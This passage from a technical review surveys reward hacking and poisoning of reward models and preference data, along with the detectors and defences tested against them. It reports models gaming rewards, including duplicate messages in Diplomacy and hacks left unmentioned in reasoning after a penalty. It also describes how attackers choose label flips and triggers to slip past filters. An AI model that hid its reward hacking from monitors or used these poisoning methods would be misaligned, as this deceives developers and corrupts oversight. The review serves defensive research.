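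Most of the reward came from supply centres, the territories that decide the game. The policy earned 1 point for each centre it gained and 0.02 points for each message it sent while units were moving, so 50 messages earned as much as one centre, regardless of their content.

To find out what changed, the team used a sparse autoencoder. A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, $x$, and a single number in that list rarely has a clear meaning. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites $x$ as a much longer list, $z$, in which nearly every entry is zero, and then tries to rebuild $x$ from it:

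$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda\lVert z\rVert_1$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The first term of the loss rewards accurate reconstruction, and the second penalises using many entries at once. Each entry, called a feature, therefore tends to activate for one recognisable thing, such as royal titles or a particular kind of error.

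The team applied this to 900 games from the successful run:

1. Feed each game's transcript to Gemma 3, a separate model with 27 billion parameters, in overlapping pieces.
2. Record the most active features for each token, out of about 262,000.
3. Combine each feature's activity over everything the policy wrote in a game, for example by taking the sum or the maximum.
4. Rank the features by how closely this activity follows the training step.
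5. Have a language model describe the top features and group similar ones.

Gemma only reads the text, so a developer can use this method without access to the policy's activations. Poison in the run also can't change how Gemma represents a sentence.

One of the growing features marked duplicate messages, each of which earned the policy 0.02 points. The ranking had led the team to these messages. While reading the games by hand, they noticed that the policy had also begun to write duplicate diary entries, which earned nothing. They then matched each habit to a feature and counted the duplicates with text-matching rules. Both counts rose late in the run, along with the features.

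For other features, Claude Sonnet 4.5 suggested 20 to 50 keywords each, and the team counted them in the policy's messages and diary entries. These counts also followed the features closely. This check confirms that a feature's description fits the text and that the habit grew, but not that the habit earned any reward.

Yan and colleagues conclude that reward hacking can spread to similar actions that earn no reward. The training algorithm, GRPO, may explain this, though they did not test whether it does. GRPO gives every action in a game the same credit, based on the game's total reward. If the games with many duplicate messages also contained duplicate diary entries, training would have reinforced both.

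About 60% of the features became more active during training, so a list of growing features will include many that contributed nothing to the reward gain, as well as some that reflect ordinary improvements. Even a test that wrongly selected only 1% of features would produce about 2,600 false leads from a dictionary of this size.

The team also tried ranking features by each game's reward, but this method can easily miss a small bonus among larger sources of reward. A game with 20 duplicate messages earned 0.4 points from them, less than half the value of one supply centre, so features of good play would tend to rank higher than those tied to the duplicates.

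The descriptions were also hard for people to use. In one study, 32 volunteers judged which of two short excerpts came from later in training, with and without a description of what had changed. Descriptions of grouped features improved accuracy in 7 of 12 cases. Those about corrupted text and tool errors, which a developer would particularly want to catch, lowered accuracy by 19 and 23 percentage points. Yan and colleagues point out that a short excerpt may not contain a rare behaviour.

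The method did detect one problem early. A feature linked to the command that ends a phase of the game began to differ between the two runs at step 6, but their rewards didn't separate until step 9. However, the team already knew which run had failed. Any two runs will differ in some of 262,000 features, and one run of each kind is not enough to estimate how often such a difference would be a false alarm. The team left monitoring a live run for future work.

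### Altering the content and scoring it again

To find out whether a behaviour earns reward, a developer has to change it and observe the score. Yan and colleagues did a version of this by telling an untrained model to adopt ten of the behaviours they had found, such as building coalitions. Its average game score rose from 38.2 to 43.7. They report a p-value of 0.006, which corresponds to 20 games per condition, but they played only ten. If the published spreads are standard deviations, the correct value is between 0.05 and 0.07. They also tested the ten behaviours together, so it is unclear which of them helped.

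An evaluator stress test is more direct, because it alters a finished output and scores it again. A sound score should barely move when the alteration changes only the surface, such as the formatting, and should fall when it damages the content. A separate check confirms that the surface changes left the meaning intact.

Here is an invented example using the 0.5 bonus for closing phrases from the previous section:

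| Version of a medical answer | Clean score | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, ending with "feel free to ask more" | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.1 |
| Closing phrase removed | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Correct dose replaced by a dangerous one | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 |

Omitting a pleasantry lowers the reward more than making a dangerous error. The developer can see this from the total rewards alone, so the test doesn't need the clean reward that the onset rule requires.

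The method's developers tested it on hand-labelled outputs. Precision is the share of flags that were correct, and recall is the share of actual cases that the method flagged.

| Setting | Labelled items | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language-model outputs | 1,200 | 74.2% | 78.6% |
| Episodes from 15 reinforcement learning environments | 2,156 | 78.4% | 81.7% |

For language models, about one flag in four was therefore wrong, and the test missed about one gamed output in five. The false-positive rate also depends on the share $\pi$ of the labelled outputs that were gamed:

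$$\text{false-positive rate} = 0.786 \times \frac{1-0.742}{0.742} \times \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$$

This gives 27% if half of the outputs were gamed and 7% if a fifth were. If only 1% of a policy's answers exploited a flaw, the share of flags that were correct would drop to about 3% with the 27% figure and 10% with the 7% figure. The labels also come from people, so the recall figure covers only gaming that people can recognise.

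False alarms on single answers matter less when a developer is testing whether one particular phrase earns a bonus, because the developer can average over many answers. Suppose removing the phrase changes the score by an amount that varies between answers with a standard deviation of 0.2. The average change over 400 answers then has a standard error of 0.01, so even a bonus of 0.05 would be easy to detect.

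The developer still has to choose what to alter, and could pick candidates from a list of features that grew during training. In the Diplomacy example, deleting duplicate messages would lower the reward, but deleting duplicate diary entries would not change it.

Poison that promotes a brand is harder to test for because the brand name is part of the content. Removing the name from an answer that recommends Shell changes the answer's meaning, so the check on meaning might reject the edit. Replacing the name with a similar one would preserve more of the answer, but the poisoned reward models in Best-of-Venom often favoured the similar name too. Deleting the whole promotional sentence would be a better test, as long as the developer compares the effect with that of deleting other sentences of similar length.

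### Finding the comparisons behind a preference

Once a developer knows that a reward model favours some content, they need to find the labels that caused this. To find such labels, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, trained two Llama reward models, with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters, on about 102,000 safety comparisons. They then trained a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 features on each model's activations.

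For every feature $i$, they added up its activity over all the chosen responses ($h_i^+$) and all the rejected ones ($h_i^-$) and calculated

$$s_i = \frac{h_i^+ - h_i^-}{h_i^+ + h_i^- + C}$$

where $C$ is the average of $h_i^+ + h_i^-$ over all features. A positive $s_i$ means that the feature is more active in chosen responses. GPT-4o rated how relevant the most lopsided features were to safety, and the team kept the 32 with the highest rating.

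They then scored each comparison. If $\Phi$ is the total activity of the features with positive $s_i$ minus that of the features with negative $s_i$, counting only these 32, and $|T|$ is a response's length in tokens, the score is

$$\text{score} = \frac{\Phi_{\text{chosen}}}{|T_{\text{chosen}}|} - \frac{\Phi_{\text{rejected}}}{|T_{\text{rejected}}|}$$

To poison the data, the team flipped the labels of the highest-scoring comparisons, which teach safety most clearly. They compared this with flipping labels at random and with flipping the labels of comparisons with the largest reward gaps. The table gives the 1-billion-parameter model's accuracy on the safety and chat parts of RewardBench. With unaltered data, accuracy was 92.3% on safety and 89.4% on chat.

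| Labels flipped | Safety: random | Safety: by reward gap | Safety: by features | Chat: random | Chat: by reward gap | Chat: by features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 93.2 | 89.9 | 83.1 | 91.9 | 88.8 | 89.1 |
| 1% | 91.9 | 86.1 | 79.7 | 89.9 | 79.6 | 89.1 |
| 2.5% | 92.0 | 82.0 | 78.1 | 88.3 | 63.7 | 87.7 |
| 5% | 92.8 | 77.7 | 71.8 | 84.1 | 57.5 | 91.3 |

Flipping about 500 well-chosen labels lowered safety accuracy by nine points but barely lowered chat accuracy. A developer who checked only general conversation would have seen no sign of the attack. Flipping labels chosen by reward gap was much easier to notice because it also damaged chat accuracy. The results were similar for the larger model, where flipping 0.5% of labels, chosen by features, lowered safety accuracy from 94.9% to 86.9% and slightly raised chat accuracy.

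To clean the data, the team removed the lowest-scoring comparisons from the original dataset. Removing 4% gave the best results:

| Model | Safety, all data | Safety, 4% removed by features | Safety, 4% removed at random | Chat, all data | Chat, 4% removed by features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 92.3 | 94.2 | 93.0 | 89.4 | 90.8 |
| 3B | 94.9 | 96.5 | 94.3 | 89.1 | 90.9 |

These gains are small, and 4% was the best of five amounts tried. With random removal alone, the smaller model's safety accuracy ranged from 91.2% to 93.0%. The poisoning results are much stronger evidence that the features identify influential comparisons.

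Shi and colleagues did not try to clean a dataset they had poisoned, so they have no detection rate or false-positive rate. The formula suggests that cleaning could work. Swapping a comparison's labels swaps the formula's two terms, which reverses the sign of the score, so the highest-scoring comparisons become the lowest-scoring ones. If the features stayed the same, removing the bottom 2% would delete all of the 0.5% that the attacker had flipped. The false-positive rate would be about 1.5%, which is low compared with the other detectors. But this is the easiest possible attack for the method to detect, because the attacker and the defender use the same score.

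The method also depends on knowing the topic of the poisoned data. The team first trained the autoencoder on general text, then on safety comparisons. When they skipped the second stage, removing 4% of the data lowered the smaller model's safety accuracy to 90.3%, below its accuracy with no cleaning. A developer who suspects poisoning but doesn't know its topic couldn't tell which data to use for that stage or which features to keep.

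Ranking features by $s_i$ doesn't require choosing a topic, but the constant $C$ lowers the scores of rare features disproportionately. Suppose $C$ is 100. A feature with a total activity of 10, all of it in chosen responses, scores $10/110 \approx 0.09$. A common feature with an activity of 600 in chosen responses and 400 in rejected ones scores $200/1{,}100 \approx 0.18$ and ranks higher, although it is far less one-sided. A brand name or trigger that appears in few comparisons could therefore rank low.

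The target of the poison in Best-of-Venom might have stayed hidden even without this constant. If the three kinds of added comparison were equally common, the target's name would appear equally often in chosen and rejected replies. A feature for the name itself would then have an $s_i$ near zero, and only a feature for praise of the name would stand out.

A feature's description can also be misleading. The top-ranked feature in SAFER had an $s_i$ of 0.59, so it was much more active in the chosen, mostly safer responses. GPT-4o described it as marking content that engages in or promotes harmful material, but it may respond to answers that name a harm in order to refuse it. A developer who acted on the description alone could remove the wrong comparisons.

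### When the visible sign falls and the behaviour doesn't

A developer who identifies the favoured content might want to penalise it during training. An error at Google illustrates the risk of doing so. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes how Google mistakenly applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to a model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and did not contribute to any production model.

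Terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but traits associated with reward hacking became 26% more common in the solutions. The share of hacks that the model never mentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Tracking only the terms would therefore have made the penalty seem to work.

The number of hacking terms is a product of three quantities:

$$\text{terms} = \text{hacks} \times \text{share mentioned} \times \text{terms per mentioned hack}$$

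A penalty on the terms can reduce any of the three, and only the first is what the developer wants. If the number of hacks rose in line with the traits in the solutions, Google's figures imply the following changes for every 100 hacks at the start:

| | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Hacks | 100 | 126 |
| Hacks never mentioned | 11 | 46 |
| Hacks mentioned | 89 | 80 |
| Terms per mentioned hack, relative to the start | 1 | 0.43 |
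| Total terms, relative to the start | 1 | 0.39 |

By this estimate, the number of openly mentioned hacks fell by only about 10%. Most of the drop in the word count came from the model writing less about each hack it mentioned.

Google compared this with a similar run in which the penalty was computed without the reasoning. Hack-related wording stayed roughly constant in that run, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the decline, although it comes from one pair of runs.

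Penalizing the visible sign of a poisoned preference could fail in the same way. Suppose a developer finds that a policy keeps praising Coca Cola, so they subtract reward whenever the name appears. The reward model still contains the preference, which in Best-of-Venom extended to Pepsi. The policy could recover the lost reward by praising Pepsi or by describing the drink without naming it, and mentions of "Coca Cola" would fall to zero. Removing the responsible comparisons and retraining the reward model avoids creating this incentive.

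*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) looks for a model's tendency to exploit a score instead of counting visible exploits. The model receives a programming task and a submitted solution, without any test results, and answers separate questions about whether the solution is correct, whether a limited evaluator would accept it, and how a wrong solution could pass. The ability to recognise such exploits can predict later hacking while the visible rate is still low. This ability remained, and was even stronger, after further tuning had partly suppressed open hacking. The last question is especially useful when the developer doesn't know what the flaw is. However, the method has been tried on code, where a hidden test can settle whether a solution works, and no such test exists for a preference about brands.

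Keeping one monitor out of training gives the policy no direct incentive to evade it, but this protection is only partial. *Held out monitors sometimes degrade even when not trained* reports preliminary experiments at Aether Research in which training against a language-model monitor sometimes weakened a separate deception probe, which reads the model's internal activations, and training against the probe sometimes weakened the monitor. Developers who rely on a held-out monitor therefore have to keep checking it against hand-labelled answers.

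## Poison chosen to pass the detector

An attacker can choose which comparisons to poison so that the policy gets past a monitor, which can also happen during training without anyone planning it. Researchers have tested several common filters against poison chosen this way, and most did badly.

### Flips on close comparisons

One simple filter is to train a reward model, remove the comparisons with the highest loss, and train again. In *RLHFPoison*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023) tested this filter against their own attack, RankPoison, which makes a policy write longer answers. Longer answers cost more because commercial services usually charge by the token.

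The team flipped 5% of the labels in a safety dataset. They chose pairs in which the rejected answer was longer and excluded those on which a clean reward model had a clear preference. They excluded these pairs to protect the policy's safety, but doing so also keeps the loss on the flipped labels low. If a clean model prefers one answer by a gap of 0.2, a flipped label has a loss of 0.80 under that model and an honest one has a loss of 0.60. An honest but unusual label that contradicts a gap of 3 has a loss of 3.05, so a filter that removes high-loss labels would remove it first.

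The random flips in this table also came from pairs in which the rejected answer was longer.

| Training data | Average answer length (tokens) | Answers longer than the clean policy's | Reward model's safety accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 63.1 | – | 69.9% | 7.4% |
| 5% random flips | 73.5 | 57.1% | 69.9% | 13.7% |
| 5% RankPoison | 85.6 | 73.1% | 69.0% | 9.9% |
| RankPoison, 5% highest loss removed | 76.8 | 65.3% | 69.9% | 12.0% |

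The filter removed about 39% of the added length, but the share of harmful answers rose from 9.9% to 12.0%, probably because the filter discarded unpoisoned comparisons that taught safety. Wang and colleagues did not report how many of the removed comparisons were poisoned. They also gave only one result per condition, so part of the rise may be due to chance. The reward model's safety accuracy returned to its clean level, so a developer who checked only that figure would have thought the filter had worked.

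Limiting the attack to close comparisons made it less conspicuous but also weaker. When the team dropped this limit, answers grew to 116 tokens, more than doubling the added length. But the share of harmful answers rose to 16.7% and safety accuracy fell to 65.8%, changes a developer would be more likely to notice.

A version with a trigger, in which the team flipped labels only for questions containing "How", left a clearer trace. On those questions, the reward model's safety accuracy was 60.2%, compared with 71.0% for a clean model, while on other questions it stayed at about 70%. A developer who measured accuracy separately for different kinds of question could have seen the difference.

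### Four defences in four domains

Wu and colleagues tested existing defences against label flips chosen to promote or demote a particular outcome. Spectral filtering removes items whose numerical representations are outliers. A loss filter removes one and a half times as many comparisons as the attacker flipped. Meta-Sift searches for a clean subset of the data. ALIBI adds noise to the labels and corrects for it statistically, which limits the influence of any one label.

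| Domain | Success of the best promotion attacks, no defence | Effect of the defences |
|---|---|---|
| Language-model safety | 100% with 0.3% of labels flipped | No significant effect from any defence tested |
| Simulated robots | About 90% in one environment and just over 50% in two others, with 10% flipped | ALIBI helped in two of three environments; spectral and loss filters mostly did little |
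| Atari games | Nearly 50% with 5% flipped | Limited; ALIBI did best, the loss filter was usually close, and the spectral filter generally failed |
| Product recommendations | 100% with 5% flipped | With 10% flipped, ALIBI cut success to about 60% for promotion and 40% for demotion; spectral and loss filters did little |

Wu and colleagues left Meta-Sift out of the language-model test because its repeated training would have taken too much compute. They ran that test only once, but ran the tests in other domains five times. They measured whether the attack still worked after each defence, but did not report what share of the flipped labels the defences removed.

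The loss filter was given the number of flipped labels, which a real developer would not know, but it still failed on the language-model data. Wu and colleagues explain that this dataset covers a limited set of prompts and responses, so many answers closely resemble the attacker's target. An attacker who flips most of the labels on those answers can therefore leave the honest labels with a higher loss than the flipped ones.

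The attack also affected the policy. In a test with a randomly chosen target answer, the trained policy chose that answer less than 1% of the time without an attack, 93% of the time with 1% of the labels flipped, and 99% with 5%.

### Poison that is easy to learn

In DPO, an attacker can benefit from the opposite choice, flipping the comparisons where a clean model most clearly favors one answer. In *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to DPO?*, Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) added a trigger to some prompts in a set of 42,537 harmlessness comparisons from HH-RLHF and flipped the labels. GPT-4 then rated the harmfulness of the resulting model's answers from 1 to 5. For Llama 2, flipping 0.5% of the comparisons, chosen for their influence on training, gave a rating of 3.42 after five passes through the data. With random selection, it took 4% to reach 3.43.

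Without a trigger, the attacker had to flip as much as 25% of the data, even with well-chosen flips. The most influential comparisons also varied by model. Mistral and Gemma shared 22% of their top 0.5%, but Llama 2 shared almost none with either, so an attacker who guesses the wrong base model could lose much of the advantage of choosing which comparisons to flip.

Pathmanathan and colleagues then tried to find the poison in datasets where 5% of the comparisons were poisoned:

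- Spectral filtering failed because the poisoned items did not separate from the clean ones.
- Grouping items by their gradients failed because the clusters made up mostly of poison contained only one to five items.
- Removing the 10% of items with the highest loss missed most of the poison, whether the team had chosen it at random, by influence score or by gradient.
- Removing items with the lowest loss caught 60% of the poison chosen by influence score, but little of the other two kinds.

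The low-loss result makes sense if models easily learn the flipped label on a clear-cut comparison with a consistent trigger. If that filter also removed 10% of the data, 30% of the examples it flagged were poisoned, and it wrongly flagged about 7% of the clean examples. The remaining poison would still make up 2.2% of the data, more than four times the 0.5% that worked on Llama 2. A low-loss filter would also be poorly suited to detecting RankPoison, which flips labels on close comparisons.

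Natural-sounding triggers are also hard for existing defences to stop. *GREAT* used varied angry phrases as triggers and poisoned 10% of the data. Without a defence, the attack succeeded 79.5% of the time on triggers seen in training. Six defences reduced this to between 53.7% and 76.4%. When GPT-5.2 was used to inspect the data, it found more of the poison, with fewer false alarms, if told that the triggers were emotional, and did better still if given their linguistic features. A developer facing an unknown attacker would not have this information.

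Detectors based on low rewards were no better for image generators. In *The Alignment Illusion*, they caught at most 3.0% of the poison at a false-positive rate of 1%. Also checking for unusually high rewards did not help, because few poisoned pairs had them.

### Poison in every split

When a developer splits the data randomly, every reward model gets some of the poison, so the attacker doesn't have to do anything to prevent disagreement. If the split is by source instead, the attacker has to poison several sources, perhaps by opening accounts with several suppliers or publishing a dataset that several suppliers reuse.

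Spreading the poison across the splits works less well if the planted pattern is hard to learn, which probably helped the vote of 20 models block a weak trigger. An attacker who knows about the splits would therefore choose a pattern that a model can learn from a few examples.

### Good answers that carry a bias

Reward-model disagreement also fails to detect poisoning when no label has been falsified. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer prompts containing "can you" in two ways. About half the time, it was meant to write a good answer that mentioned "AI", and the rest of the time a poor answer that didn't. GPT-4.1 then ranked the model's answers for helpfulness and harmlessness, and the best and worst answers to each prompt became a preference pair.

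In 41.2% of the comparisons labelled by GPT-4.1, the chosen answer contained "AI" and the rejected one did not. The reverse happened in 0.1%. When people labelled the answers instead, the figures were 36.1% and 1.3%. GPT-4.1 preferred the answer without the word in 79.4% of pairs with otherwise similar content, so it was not biased towards the word. But the reward model trained on its labels preferred the answer with the word in 76.9% of such pairs. After PPO or DPO, nearly all of the policy's answers contained "AI", up from 19%.

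Re-scoring these labels would correct little, because the chosen answers really were better. Splitting the data wouldn't help either, since each split would contain the same link between quality and the word.

Reward models trained on other data did not stop the bias. Hahm and colleagues used four public reward models to select the best of up to 16 answers. When two answers had similar content, all four models scored the one without "AI" higher. Yet the word became more common in the selected answers as the number of candidates grew, because the better answers happened to contain it.

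Training the reward model on a trusted source, as Baumgärtner and colleagues recommend, is therefore not enough here. A clean reward model can discourage harmful answers by scoring them low, but here there are good reasons for it to score the biased answers high.

Combining reward models didn't help either. WARM averages the weights of several reward models, and the policy trained with the averaged model reached a bias rate of 100%. Two methods designed to ignore irrelevant features held the rate to 59% and 67%, but those policies' answers beat the original model's only 64% and 70% of the time, compared with more than 90% for WARM.

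The bias spreads only if the biased answers are also better. Choosing the best of 16 answers raised the share of biased ones from 11.0% to 33.2% when they were slightly better, but did not raise it when they were about equally good. An attacker could also exploit this through the data alone. In a dataset made up mostly of ordinary HH-RLHF comparisons, it was enough that 5% of the comparisons paired a better, biased answer with a worse, unbiased one.

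Hahm and colleagues suggest checking whether a model's answers to one prompt form two distinct groups with different rewards. Their test samples 512 answers, splits them into higher-reward and lower-reward halves, and looks for a gap between the halves in a language model's internal representations. It flagged 50 of 200 prompts for the manipulated model and two for an ordinary one. The most common two-word phrase in the flagged prompts was "can you", so the test can help identify an unknown trigger.

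However, it had a false-positive rate of 56% when used to detect triggered prompts. Its AUROC was 0.74, meaning it would rank a randomly chosen triggered prompt above a randomly chosen ordinary one 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The team built the link between quality and bias deliberately and left open whether such a link arises in normal training.

The reward model trained on these labels scores answers higher when they contain the word, so comparing answers with and without the word would expose it. The four public models would pass that test, so with them the developer would have to notice the word spreading through the policy's answers.

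### A fixed checker leaves nothing to compare

Some reinforcement learning uses a program, rather than a learned reward model, to check whether a maths answer is correct or whether code passes its tests. Ten copies of the program would always agree, so an ensemble adds nothing.

Guo and colleagues planted a backdoor in this kind of training by adding about 200 prompts, without altering the checker. The prompts made the policy more likely to earn its reward if it also complied with a harmful request. The checker still judged the maths or code correctly, and a second, independently written checker would have given the same scores.

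About 200 poisoned prompts had a similar effect at each dataset size tested, so their number mattered more than their share of the data. Total reward and entropy, a measure of how varied the policy's output is, both looked normal during training. The spread of rewards on the poisoned prompts shrank as harmful answers became more common, but a developer would have to know which prompts were poisoned to see this. Existing defences reduced the attack's success by only about 10% on average.

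The attack's trigger is a long set of instructions, which Guo and colleagues acknowledge is easier to detect than a short phrase. Inspecting the prompts is therefore a more promising defense against this attack than comparing rewards.

### Limiting the harm without finding the poison

A developer can try to limit the effect of any set of flipped labels without identifying them. Yang and colleagues proved such a limit for Trim-K, their method of removing the pairs whose answers differ most. The developer chooses $K$, an upper bound on the number of flipped labels among $N$ comparisons. Each comparison has an impact score $s$, the size of the change that flipping its label would make to its training gradient. The score is the same whether or not the label has been flipped.

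Trim-K removes the $K$ comparisons with the highest scores. If $\delta$ is the highest score left, the gradient on the attacked data differs from the gradient on the full clean data by at most

$$B + \frac{K\delta}{N-K}, \qquad B \le \frac{K\delta + \sum_{j=1}^{K} s_{(j)}}{N}$$

where $s_{(j)}$ is the $j$-th highest score. The term $B$ is the error from discarding honest data, and the other term covers any flips that remain. The limit applies to every choice of up to $K$ flips, including those by an attacker who knows the method.

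The limit doesn't prove that trimming is better than doing nothing, because with no defence, $K$ flips can shift the average gradient by at most $\sum_{j=1}^{K} s_{(j)}/N$, and the ceiling on $B$ alone is at least that large. Suppose there are 100,000 comparisons, $K$ is 1,000, the top 1,000 scores average 0.2, and the highest score left is 0.05.

| | Largest possible shift in the gradient |
|---|---|
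| No defence | 0.0020 |
| Trim-K, if removing the pairs causes no error | 0.0005 |
| Trim-K, if $B$ is at its ceiling | 0.0030 |

Trimming therefore helps most when the removed pairs contain much the same information as the rest. Yang and colleagues say that their theorem does not rank defences. They also offer a softer version of trimming that keeps every pair but gives less weight to the high-impact ones.

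The limit on the gradient implies a limit on how far the policy can move from one trained on clean data, however long training continues. The proof covers DPO with a simple class of policies whose parameters stay near their starting point. The developer also has to choose $K$ without knowing the number of flips. If $K$ is too low, the guarantee doesn't apply, and if it is too high, the developer discards useful data.

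### Limiting what one source can contribute

A developer can make well-chosen flips harder to insert by limiting each source's share of the data. Wu and colleagues point out that their safety data comes from an open dataset of about 330,000 items labelled by only 70 people. Four malicious annotators could poison nearly 6% of it. If the work was divided evenly, each person labelled about 1.4%, several times the 0.3% that was enough in the language-model test.

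One recommended defense is to have many annotators each label a small part of the data. If no account may supply more than a share $c$ of the labels, an attacker who needs to supply a share $\rho$ must control at least $\rho/c$ accounts. With a cap of 0.01%, reaching 0.3% takes 30 accounts. But the developer would need at least 10,000 annotators and would have to stop one person from opening 30 accounts.

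They also recommend collecting several labels for each comparison and taking the majority. Suppose four of the 70 annotators collude, and the developer assigns annotators to each comparison at random. The colluders would outnumber the honest annotators on about 0.7% of comparisons with three labels each, and on 0.07% with five. Five labels cost five times as much as one. On close comparisons, which are the ones RankPoison flips, honest votes may also split, letting a single malicious vote decide the result.

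A percentage cap could be too loose to stop the attack by Guo and colleagues. If 200 prompts were still enough in a dataset of a million, they would be only 0.02% of it, so developers should limit the number of items per source as well. A cap on annotators would not prevent the bias in *Alignment Tampering*, because the annotators there are honest and the answers come from the developer's own model.

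### Detectors and the attacks they faced

In the table, "not tested" means that the researchers in that row did not run such a test, though others may have. No row includes an attacker known to have designed the poison against that row's detector, although the guarantees for token voting and Trim-K cover such an attacker.

| Detector or defence | Attack it faced | Did the attacker know of it? | Measured result |
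|---|---|---|---|
| Clean reward model compared with a poisoned one, Baumgärtner and colleagues | Added comparisons that promote or disparage a name | No | Disagreement on at least 65.6% of poisoned-over-preferred pairs in HH-RLHF and 25.1% in SHP; false alarms not tested |
| Ten reward models that re-score labels | None; ordinary annotation errors | Not tested | GPT-4 agreed with 16.4% of the most suspect labels; detection of poison not tested |
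| Two reward models that filter each other's data | Random flips of up to 40% | No | Accuracy rose from 60.6% to 69.4% on Skywork-Reward with 40% flipped; detection rate not tested |
| Reward models trained on disjoint splits | No test found | No test found | No test found |
| COBRA's trusted and suspicious cohorts | Corrupted feedback | Unclear | Accuracy rose from 48% to 73% |
| Disagreement about new responses (Adv-RM) | None; accidental flaws | Not tested | Correlation of −0.70 with true quality among adversarial responses; detection of poison not tested |
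| Vote of 20 models on each token | Trigger that promotes a name, 10% poison | No | Highest attack success fell from 48.9% to 5.73% |
| Agent that reads the training log | Planted reward bonus | No | Alerts in 6 of 6 exploited runs, with an average error of 20 steps; clean runs not tested |
| Sparse autoencoder on training transcripts | None; unplanned habits | Not tested | Found duplicate messages; false-alarm rate not tested |
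| Evaluator stress test | None; hand-labelled gaming | Not tested | For language models, 74.2% of flags correct and 78.6% of cases found |
| Sparse-autoencoder scores for comparisons (SAFER) | Flips chosen with the same scores | Not tested | Cleaning of poisoned data not tested |
| Removal of the 5% highest-loss comparisons, Wang and colleagues | RankPoison | No | Longer answers fell from 73.1% to 65.3%; harmful answers rose from 9.9% to 12.0% |
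| Spectral filter, loss filter and ALIBI, Wu and colleagues | Flips chosen to promote or demote an outcome | No | Attack stayed nearly 100% successful on language-model data; detection rate not tested |
| Spectral, gradient and loss filters, Pathmanathan and colleagues | Random and selected flips with a trigger, against DPO | No | Best result: the low-loss filter caught 60% of one kind of poison |
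| Low-reward detectors, *The Alignment Illusion* | Poisoned image preferences | Unclear | At most 8.6% caught at a 5% false-positive rate |
| Six backdoor defences, *GREAT* | Varied angry triggers, 10% poison | No | Attack success fell from 79.5% to between 53.7% and 76.4% |
| Two-group test, Hahm and colleagues | Bias tied to answer quality | No | AUROC of 0.74; false-positive rate of 56% |
| Total reward and entropy curves, Guo and colleagues | About 200 poisoned prompts with a fixed checker | No | No significant deviation |
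| Trim-K, Yang and colleagues | Flips of the pairs whose answers differ most | No | Divergence from the clean policy fell from 0.155 to 0.018; the method does not identify poison |
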